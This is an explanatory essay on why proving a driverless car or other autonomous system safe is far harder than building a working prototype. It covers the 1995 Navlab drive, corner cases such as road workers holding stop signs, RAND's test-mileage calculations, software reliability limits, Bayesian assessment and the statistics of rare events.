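# Why proving that an autonomous system is safe is harder than building a working prototype

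## What separates a working prototype from a system shown to be safe

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and an insulin pump that sets its own doses is another. A prototype is an early version that engineers build to find out whether the machine can do the task at all. Before people ride in such a machine or live next to it, they usually also want good reason to believe that it will almost never fail dangerously, even in situations that nobody tried. Engineers call the support for that belief *assurance evidence*, which might be a road test, a simulation, a mathematical proof, a trial on patients or a record of crashes. Driverless cars make a good main example because their prototypes worked so early and people have argued about their safety for so long since.

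### The 1995 drive

Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University left Pittsburgh on July 23, 1995, in a Pontiac minivan that could steer itself, and reached San Diego on July 31. Carnegie Mellon's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) describes the steering program, RALPH, which used video of the road to find the centre of the lane from its markings, its edges, ruts and even the position of the car ahead. Jochem recalls in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015) that the team built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000, and that the computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%.

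That figure covers steering only. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page on the vehicle, *Navlab 5*. They also took the wheel where new pavement had no lane markings yet and where the program failed because of low sun or shadows. The 52 miles they steered matter more to safety than the other 2,797, because the first unmarked stretch could have put the van in a ditch if nobody had been aboard.

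The percentage of a trip that a system drives itself doesn't show how often it drops out. Robohub's *Delphi completes trans-continental drive and Hyundai goes big* (2015) reports that on a long highway drive by the pioneer Ernst Dickmanns in 1995, the system drove 95% of the time but dropped out about every 10 kilometres. The percentage alone makes the system sound nearly finished.

Pomerleau recalled that in 1995 the team expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. In 2015 a car from the supplier Delphi crossed the country doing 99% of its own driving, less than one percentage point more than the minivan in 1995, although the minivan only steered. Paid service without a driver came later. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers in the summer of 2019, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo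 Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. On October 8, 2020, 25 years after the minivan reached San Diego, Waymo announced that it was opening the driverless service in Phoenix to the general public (Waymo, 2020).

The difficulty of proving safety explains only part of the 25 years. RALPH kept a van in its lane, but a taxi has to do much more, so much of the time went into building abilities the 1995 van lacked. A fairer comparison starts from a prototype that could already do the whole job. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described one in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took him for a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He thought the technology was very close. Customers first rode without a safety driver five years later, in one suburban area.

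### One success against every situation

Demonstrating a prototype supports the claim that the machine can complete at least one trip, which one success proves. To call the machine safe is to claim that, across all the trips it will ever make in service, it will cause serious harm less often than some agreed limit. A successful trip is evidence about the situations that came up on that trip, and the demonstrator chose the route, the weather, and perhaps which of several attempts to show.

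Safety claims about driverless cars are usually about how often they fail. Hardly anyone claims that a driverless car never crashes, a claim that a single crash would refute. Neither one crash nor one good trip is enough to test a claim about a rate, so supporters and critics both need a count of failures over a known amount of driving. For deadly crashes, that amount is very large.

Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. A demonstration needs only the first nine, but in his experience every nine takes about the same amount of work.

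If Karpathy is right that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, then developers who want to cut a system's failure rate from one trip in 10 to one in 100,000 need four more nines, each taking as much work as the first. The amount of testing needed to show that they have succeeded grows much faster, because confirming that failures are ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many trips. Over four nines, that comes to about 10,000 times as many trips.

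Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression, and he was unsure whether his five years at Tesla had brought two nines or three. But the tenfold growth in testing with each added nine does not depend on his impression, because it follows from counting rare events. If later nines are harder to build than earlier ones, developers are in a worse position than he described.

### A worker with a stop sign

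An example makes the vocabulary of safety engineering easier to follow. A car comes to roadworks on a two-lane road. One lane is closed, and traffic from the two directions takes turns using the open lane. A worker holds a pole with a sign that reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other.

In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares two situations that look almost identical. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. The difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Bright clothing or visible roadworks may help the car tell the two apart, though the roadworks may be around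 a corner.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, includes limits of place, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road and traffic. A maker could leave roadworks out of the domain, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Under the University of York's guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the maker still has to show that the car detects when it has left its domain and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by a manoeuvre that minimises risk. A car that avoids roadworks must therefore be able to recognise them, and the worker with the sign may be the first part it sees.

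Waymo (2023) listed hand-held signs among the challenges it prepares its cars for. Even so, around January 2025 Futurism reported on a video in which a Waymo car stopped in front of a construction worker and did not turn left. The worker was waving the car on with one arm while pointing a stop sign at it. It is unclear why the car stopped, though a Reddit user reasonably pointed out that the worker was holding a big red stop sign.

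That car was a nuisance rather than a *hazard*, which is a situation that can lead to harm. In the roadworks case, the hazard is a car entering the open lane while oncoming traffic has its turn. Whether it causes a crash depends on whether anyone is coming. As Koopman writes, "Getting lucky doesn't scale," so engineers count the hazard even when the lane turns out to be empty, because over enough trips it will not be.

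*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Suppose the requirement is to stop at a stop sign, wait until the way looks clear, then go. Testers put up a sign, the car does all of this, and it passes. *Validation* means checking that a system which meets its requirements is safe and fit for its real use. The same car fails validation because it stops for the worker, sees an empty lane, and drives off towards traffic that is about to come round the bend. The car did what was required, but the requirement is wrong, so testers could check the car against it for years without finding a fault.

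A *corner case* is a situation that was missing or scarce in development and testing, often because it combines ordinary things in a rare way. Many writers, including Koopman, call this an "edge case". Any good set of training images will include people, poles and stop signs, but combining the three changes what the car should do. There are very many such combinations, so together they can account for much of the risk even if each is unlikely. A corner case can also be common in the world. Koopman's example is the high-visibility vest, which is a corner case for a car whose developers kept away from construction zones.

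Correcting one fault can also make another worse. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that Jason Carr, an Arizona man, stood by the road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and Waymo cars stopped for him until he walked away or hid the shirt. Some commenters thought the cars had stopped because he was a pedestrian. If they did stop because of the shirt, a developer who makes the car more likely to obey handheld stop signs should expect it to stop more often for signs on shirts.

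*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the safety measures are in place. The developers may train the car on thousands of hand-held signs and give it a remote assistant, a person who can advise it from a control centre. Some risk would remain because the assistant helps only if the car requests help, and Koopman points out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not encountered before. For him, the question is whether developers can catch enough corner cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all. This pessimistic judgement should be tested against crash records, since the stop-sign example cannot settle it.

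### Why machine learning widens the gap

The requirement in the stop-sign example was wrong, but it was written down, so a reviewer could have spotted the flaw. With machine learning, there is often no written requirement to review. Developers show the system many labelled examples, and it forms its own statistical model of what a stop sign is. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) starts from the "V model" of development, in which engineers write requirements and designs down one side of the V and match each document with a test on the other side. In their slides for the same work, Koopman and Wagner say that training data take the place of requirements in a machine-learning system. But no one can find a missing requirement by reading through a set of images, as a reviewer might with a written document.

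*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a 2020 summary of a talk by Karpathy, describes how Tesla dealt with stop signs half hidden by leaves. The team trained a rough detector for such signs, sent it to customers' cars, and got back tens of thousands of similar images, which they used to improve the system. But a tester who wants to know how much of a sign leaves can cover before the car misses it cannot look up the answer in those images.

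The system may also have learned something other than what its developers meant to teach. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, from 2016, Koopman imagined a team that trains a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around. The car might learn to recognise people or just orange shirts, and it would pass the team's tests either way. His group later found a similar failure in a real system, an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones, where workers are likely to wear yellow.

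Koopman and Wagner place learning from examples among five challenges for testing driverless cars:

- **Driver out of the loop.** Conventional car-safety analysis gives credit for a driver who can correct a fault. An empty front seat earns none.
- **Complex requirements.** Good driving depends on so much context that a complete written list of rules is hard to produce, as the two stop signs suggest.
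- **Non-deterministic algorithms.** Some route-planning software generates candidate paths at random and picks the best, so the same test may not give the same result twice.
- **Inductive learning algorithms.** The system generalises from examples, and a case that the examples left out may produce behaviour nobody expected.
- **Fail-operational systems.** A driverless car cannot just switch off when a part breaks. It has to keep working long enough to stop somewhere safe.

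Only the challenge of inductive learning is about machine learning as such, and the paper does not present the problem as hopeless. Among other measures, it proposes a simple, conventionally written monitor that can overrule the learned software when it does something unsafe. The difficulty then shifts to the monitor, because its designers must define "unsafe" in advance. A monitor that forbids driving into an occupied lane would help at the roadworks only once the oncoming car was in view.

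In a more recent objection, Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large models supply with almost no extra work. A car using such a model would, he suggested, understand someone waving it down the road without special training. Karpathy doubted that the models would save that much work. Even if Patel is right, a more capable car isn't necessarily easier to prove safe. A general model that interprets the gesture correctly has no more of a written specification than the older system had, so the people who must vouch for it still have to infer its safety from the cases they tried.

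### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

People arguing over whether an autonomous system is safe enough often say that the burden of proof lies with the other side. "Burden of proof" has three meanings, and people switch between them.

In ordinary reasoning, the burden of proof determines what to assume by default. For example, if nobody has evidence about how a car responds to hand-held signs, it determines whether we should presume that the car can handle them. Koopman argues that "you can't just assume this stuff is going to work."

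For a regulator, the burden of proof determines who must produce evidence before a product may be used. The software engineer Matthieu Roy told IEEE Spectrum that an aircraft cannot take off unless it passes independent safety tests. The US road-safety regulator's 2016 guidelines for automated cars made such tests optional.

Courts usually consider the question after somebody has been hurt. The burden of proof determines which party must prove which facts, and who loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In a typical civil claim, it initially falls on the injured person. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. Civil courts commonly require only that a fact be more likely than not.

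The answers can differ for the same car, and the details depend on local law. A regulator may allow the car on the road without requiring any test with a hand-held sign, while a careful observer may still have no good reason to think it is safe there. If the car then drives past the worker and hits someone, the victim may be the first person who has to prove anything.

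## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

The best safety record a developer can show for a driverless car is one with no deaths, but how much that record proves depends on its length.

### The 3/λ rule

Suppose deaths occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). That chance is 37% after 1/λ miles and 14% after 2/λ miles. It falls to 5% after 2.996/λ miles, which engineers round to 3/λ.

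*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US research organisation RAND, puts the 2013 rate for American drivers at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet that kills as often as human drivers do would cover that distance without a death only one time in 20, so a fleet that manages it gives fair grounds to believe that its rate is lower. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the distance is 4.6 divided by the rate, or about 423 million miles. For 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles are enough.

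The 95% means that a fleet with a death rate at or above the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a fleet that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none.

### RAND's three questions

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so besides the failure-free case, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The table gives their results at 95% confidence. The times assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, a larger fleet than any they knew of.

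| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (human rate: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, from a record with no failures | 275 million miles, or 12.5 years | 3.9 million miles, or 2 months | 1.6 million miles, or 1 month |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years | 125 million miles, or 5.7 years | 51 million miles, or 2.3 years |
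| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles, or 500 years | 161 million miles, or 7.3 years | 65 million miles, or 3 years |

The human rates cover all motor vehicles. Kalra and Paddock note that excluding motorcycles would lower the human death rate and increase the number of miles needed.

Measuring a fatality rate precisely takes billions of miles because small counts vary widely by chance. When events happen at random and the average count is x, the actual count is typically within about √x of it, so a precise estimate needs a large count. Estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. No developer could run that test before selling the cars, since the estimate would not reach that precision until 96 people had died.

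Showing a 20% improvement is harder still. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer about 99. The fleet's count would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so a gap of 25 is large enough to detect. Over 275 million miles, the expected deaths are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to distinguish. Smaller improvements take even more miles to show. For a fleet that is only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving.

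The 5 billion miles also cited for the 20% improvement comes from the same study, but at that distance a fleet that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing the test. At 11 billion miles, the chance rises to 80%. A regulator could set a lower standard, such as requiring that the cars be at most slightly less safe than human drivers. A fleet that was in fact safer than human drivers could then be shown to meet that standard in fewer miles.

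Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove safety by test-driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so the required failure-free distance no longer looks so remote. But Waymo accumulated those miles largely by running a taxi service, after release. The 3/λ rule would apply to them only if the same software had driven them all without a death.

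### One failure in a billion flights

Decades earlier, aviation engineers faced a much harder version of this problem, because they commonly set the acceptable probability of failure for critical systems as low as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, worked out what it would take to confirm such a figure by testing.

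Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. That is a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten. Even then, one failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate. Under the 3/λ rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets its target would take three times as long, with no failures.

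At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 2,700 times the rate in the aircraft example. So a large taxi fleet can now drive far enough to be compared with human drivers, but that distance does little to provide aviation's level of assurance. Showing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

Butler and Finelli treat software failures as random because the inputs are random. Nobody knows when a program will next receive an input it gets wrong. Software can therefore have a failure rate, even though programs don't wear out and will usually repeat a mistake when the same input returns.

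### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

As developers fix a program, it fails less often. An obvious shortcut is to plot this improvement and extend the line to the reliability they need. Engineers have built many statistical models, called *reliability growth models*, to do this.

Butler and Finelli tried the shortcut on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, A1, the chance of failure on a single input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the failure rates lie roughly on a straight line that drops to about a quarter of its previous value with each fix.

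A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. If it may fail on only one flight in a billion, its chance of failing on any one input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend line for program A1 is extended, it reaches that level after 23 fixes. But nobody can fix bug 23 until it causes a failure, which by that stage would happen about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. The same calculation for five other programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight, which nobody could check.

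Running the tests faster than real time helps with systems that seldom have to act. If a system takes one input a month and each test lasts a tenth of a second, testers can run the necessary inputs in 16 days. This doesn't work for flight controls and driverless cars because they take inputs continuously.

Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that debugging slows down because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In fault records from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years. His more serious objection to growth models for safety-critical software is that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier trend contains no information about that.

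### Why several versions may fail together

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing spares, and they could protect against software faults in a similar way. Three teams could each write the program from the same specification, and the aircraft could follow whichever answer at least two of the programs agree on.

If the versions fail independently, the gain is enormous. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. The chance that at least two fail on the same input is then about 3 × 10⁻¹². A program that runs once a second would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour, and testers would only have had to measure three ordinary programs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

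The engineers John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood gives two reasons. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The road worker with the stop sign could be such an input. Two teams could train separate vision programs that both fail to recognize the worker's signal, because neither team had collected pictures of road workers holding stop signs.

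Testing a particular set of versions can't practically establish that they fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failures, and the testers would conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is. Joint failures are so rare that measuring their rate takes as long as testing the whole system would.

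Littlewood does see promise in one arrangement, a complicated main system with a backup so simple that engineers may be able to prove it free of faults. If they put the chance of a remaining fault in the backup at 1 in 100, and tests show that the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, multiplying the two gives one in a million. This calculation also assumes independence, in this case between the main system's failures and whether the backup is faulty. He finds that much easier to believe than that two faulty programs will fail on different inputs.

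These are limits on what people can show before a system enters service. The system may still be reliable, and Littlewood points out that the in-service records of recent civil aircraft supported the claims made for them beforehand. He adds that equally competent engineers were wrong about the European rocket Ariane 5, so the aircraft's good records don't establish that expert judgement can replace the missing tests.

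### How far prior belief can help

So far the only evidence has been the test itself, but developers usually also know how carefully they built the system and how similar systems have fared. *Bayesian* statistics lets them include this knowledge. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates these probabilities as the results come in. The initial probabilities are called the *prior*.

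In 1993 Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini used a simple Bayesian argument to show that a clean record adds little confidence when the prior is weak. If every failure rate is considered equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for as many hours again. More generally, the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. To be 95% sure of the next thousand hours, an assessor would first need 19,000 failure-free hours. Anyone who claims much more than this after a short test must have had the extra confidence before the test, and should be able to explain its source.

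Writing down a complete prior is risky, though. An assessor may have good reason to be 90% sure that the failure rate is below some level, but no idea how the probability is spread above and below it. Filling in the rest with a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the conclusion when failures are rare. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends a method called *conservative Bayesian inference* to road testing. The assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend, and the method uses the complete prior that fits this part and gives the least favourable conclusion.

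In one example, developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% sure they have succeeded. The safety claim is more modest, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, but it must be supported with 95% probability.

The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the developers' goal and the remaining 10% just above the human death rate, where a bad car is hardest to detect because its record looks so much like an acceptable car's. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A run of n clean miles multiplies them by roughly e^(λn), where λ is the human death rate per mile, because a good car is almost certain to achieve such a run and a bad one has about an e^(−λn) chance. The factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles,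 a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

An assessor who starts out only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9, which must grow 171-fold, and that takes 476 million miles. Deaths also raise the mileage needed. In a scenario with 43 deaths, even the assessor who began 90% sure would need 79 billion miles to claim a rate 20% below the human one, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method. Neither assessor could claim that the car is safer than the developers' goal, however long its clean record, because neither had stated any belief about rates below that goal.

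The saving of 206 million miles is real, but it depends on justifying 90% confidence, before any road test, that the whole car is 100 times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a simple safety subsystem, like the monitor Koopman and Wagner proposed, which engineers can check by conventional means. Such checks reasonably support the claim that the subsystem does its job, but they are weaker support for the claim about the whole car, because the monitor cannot catch every danger. The paper leaves open how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

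### What the calculations take for granted

However an assessor does the calculation, the recorded miles have to resemble the miles to come. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) was written for engineers tempted to put hours from an operating log straight into the formula. It requires that the probability of failure be constant, that each outcome be independent of earlier ones, and that every failure have been detected. It also requires future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

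One example is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the operating log but occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even if the log is long and shows no failures. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

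Road tests can break the same condition in many ways. Suppose one mile in 100 of real driving passes through roadworks, and the test routes avoid them. A car that kills someone once in every million miles of roadworks could complete 275 million test miles without a death. In service, its roadworks deaths alone would amount to one per 100 million miles driven, nearly the human rate for all driving. The safety engineer Peter Bishop read RAND's graph as showing that a million miles would be enough for crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced.

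No two days of traffic are the same, so a strict demand for identical conditions would rule out every road record. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate and independent miles as a workable approximation in many cases. A sensible assessor would probably look hardest at the differences that could hide a dangerous failure.

Independence can also fail, less obviously, because cars share the same software. If a thousand such cars all drive the same streets in the same fog, their miles may reveal little more than a few cars' miles would. If a new kind of road sign appears on those streets and the software misreads it, every car starts making that mistake on the same day. Zhao and colleagues leave correlated failures to future work, so their figures, like RAND's, don't allow for them.

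The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If it took ten years to show that a fleet was safer than human drivers were at the start, the benchmark might be out of date by the end.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The hardest condition for a driverless car to meet is that its software stays the same. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood advises treating a program after a fix "as if it were a new program" and counting only the failure-free running since then. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes a similar point about the RAND calculation, which he considers dated. He says that every software update, which may come as often as weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience.

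If the count reset to zero every week, a developer would have to drive 275 million failure-free miles between updates. That would take about 65,000 cars driving at 25 miles per hour, day and night.

Restarting the mileage count from zero seems too strict when an update corrects a street name on the passengers' screen, but carrying every mile forward is too generous when the developers have retrained the part of the software that recognises people. Zhao and colleagues make the number of further miles depend on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from their example. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more, and at 80% it needs 170 million more.

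That last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch because the assessor has less direct evidence about the new version. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the developers' goal, but is only 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. Developers who can make the original case again for the new version would do better to start over than to rely on the comparison. Small doubts also make a large difference. A 1% chance that an update made the car worse adds 19 million miles to the requirement, and it is hard to see how anyone could be more than 99% sure about a retrained network.

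During road tests, developers record *disengagements*, the occasions on which the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. These have become rarer over the years. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend across versions useful for planning tests but unsafe to use as proof of safety. The count depends on the driver as well as the car, because a nervous driver intervenes when nothing is wrong and a driver who has come to trust the car may miss a real danger. The trend also has the same weakness as the line through program A1's bugs, since the latest update may have made the car less safe.

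### Where the numbers are within reach

The 3/λ rule requires an impractical amount of testing only when λ is very small. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the amounts for less extreme targets. To show that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), testers need 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%. To show that a continuously running system fails no more than once per 100,000 hours on average, they need 300,000 hours without a failure for 95% confidence, which 100 units could complete in about four months. Ladkin and Littlewood think that engineers should routinely show that safety software meets its reliability target, but they know of very few cases where anyone has.

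Littlewood describes a case from nuclear power, where a protection system acts only when something has gone wrong in the reactor. To have 99% confidence that the system's failure probability is no higher than one in 10,000, engineers need about 46,000 demands on it without a failure. They ran a test of that kind on the protection software at Sizewell B, a British power station, but only after the station had its licence. For the licensing decision, experts had intensive tests that did not represent real demands, so they had to weigh these alongside other evidence. They agreed that all the evidence supported a figure of one in 1,000, ten times worse than the original requirement. A reassessment of the rest of the plant then showed that one in 1,000 was good enough.

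Driverless cars have no comparably modest target for deaths, unless people accept cars that kill more often than human drivers. Crashes and injuries are more frequent, so they can be measured over fewer miles. In RAND's table, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, or 3.9 million without a reported injury, is enough to show that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers on that measure. Real fleets have crashes, so the bottom row is a better guide, but even there 65 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in crashes, and 161 million a 20% improvement in injuries. To draw conclusions about deaths from these counts, an assessor must assume that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. A car that rarely had minor collisions but sometimes drove past the worker with the stop sign into oncoming traffic would do well on the crash count and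 could still kill more people.

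## Why rare situations keep producing new failures

Test driving measures how often a car fails, and each time the car mishandles something, developers can find the cause, fix it and continue testing. How much safer these fixes make the car depends on how many different things can go wrong.

### The heavy tail ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

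Suppose developers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time they see it, and all kinds are equally harmful. The chance that a given kind does not appear in n miles is e^(−n/m), where m is the average number of miles between its appearances. On average, the same share of the original risk remains.

| Miles driven | Risk left with 100 kinds | Risk left with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
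| 1 million | 99% | 99.999% |
| 100 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 99% |
| 100 billion | practically none | 37% |

Suppose an autonomous vehicle initially meets a surprise it can't handle about once every million miles, and its developers fix each kind of surprise after seeing it once. There could be 100 equally common kinds or 100,000. After a million miles, the developers have probably seen about one surprise and can't tell which is the case. After a billion miles, if there were 100 kinds, they have almost certainly fixed them all. If there were 100,000, they have fixed nearly 1,000, about ten times as many, yet the average distance between surprises has risen only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

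Real roads presumably have both common and rare surprises. If half the risk came from 50 common kinds of surprise and half from 50,000 rare kinds, driving a billion miles and fixing the problems found would double the distance between surprises. The next billion miles would increase that distance by only about 1%. Developers who had seen only the early improvement would have no reason to expect it to stop.

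A *heavy tail* is a distribution in which many rare events together carry much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that with such a distribution, test driving and fixing each failure might never be enough to reach acceptable safety. The car would also have to detect when it had met something new and stay safe. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the slides because the example works out the consequences of a heavy tail without establishing that real roads have one.

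### Where corner cases come from

Some corner cases come from conditions in which nobody collected data. In an example from Koopman's 2026 essay, a car trained only on dry and wet days has not learned how to respond to a frozen or flooded road. Gaps between familiar conditions are easier to overlook. After rain, a road may be damp but free of puddles, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Developers can collect the missing data once they notice either kind of gap.

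Other events can occur in the conditions the developers sampled but are too rare to have turned up. Spilled oil, for example, can make a road slippery on a dry day. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million Powerball tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly not include a winning ticket, even though the grand prize matters most to players. He estimates that a driver who bought three tickets for every mile driven would be about as likely to win the grand prize as to die in a crash.

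New combinations of familiar things, like the road worker holding a stop sign, are probably the hardest to exhaust. A list of 1,000 ordinary objects, attributes and circumstances contains about 166 million sets of three. Nearly all of them are harmless or impossible, but nobody can check them all to find the few that should change how a car drives. One example in Koopman (2026), *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, is a standing pedestrian travelling at 20 miles per hour, presumably on a scooter.

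People meet strange combinations too. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because the scene felt wrong. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that Koopman couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. He didn't need to have seen this before, because noticing that it was odd gave him time to work out why.

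### The curse of rarity

Finding a rare danger doesn't guarantee that a car can learn to handle it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace the difficulty to the way neural networks learn. A training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust the network's parameters for each one, and applies the average adjustment. If one example in a million involves a danger and each batch holds 1,000 examples, 999 batches in 1,000 contain no danger. Those batches still change the network, but they contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash.

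Liu and Feng prove a lower bound on the size of this effect. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing, on average, to the change that would make the car safer, but that the change computed from an ordinary example is typically as large as the change computed from a dangerous one. Ordinary examples therefore add noise. If a share ρ of the examples are dangerous, the variance of the average change is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program set every ordinary example's contribution to zero.

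An earlier version, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives one in a million as a typical value of ρ, which makes the variance a million times larger. Averaging over more examples reduces the variance proportionally, so the program would need a million times as many examples to calculate the change with the same precision.

Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumption of equal size is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once a network drives well in ordinary traffic, ordinary examples should produce smaller changes, so the penalty is probably less than a million. But ρ also shrinks as the car gets safer, because it gets into fewer dangerous situations from which it could learn.

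Liu and Feng don't consider it essential whether the distribution of dangers has a long tail. They are right about learning, since a network would struggle to learn even a single well-known danger if that danger made up a millionth of the data. The tail matters more to developers who still have to discover the dangers, as Koopman's two worlds show.

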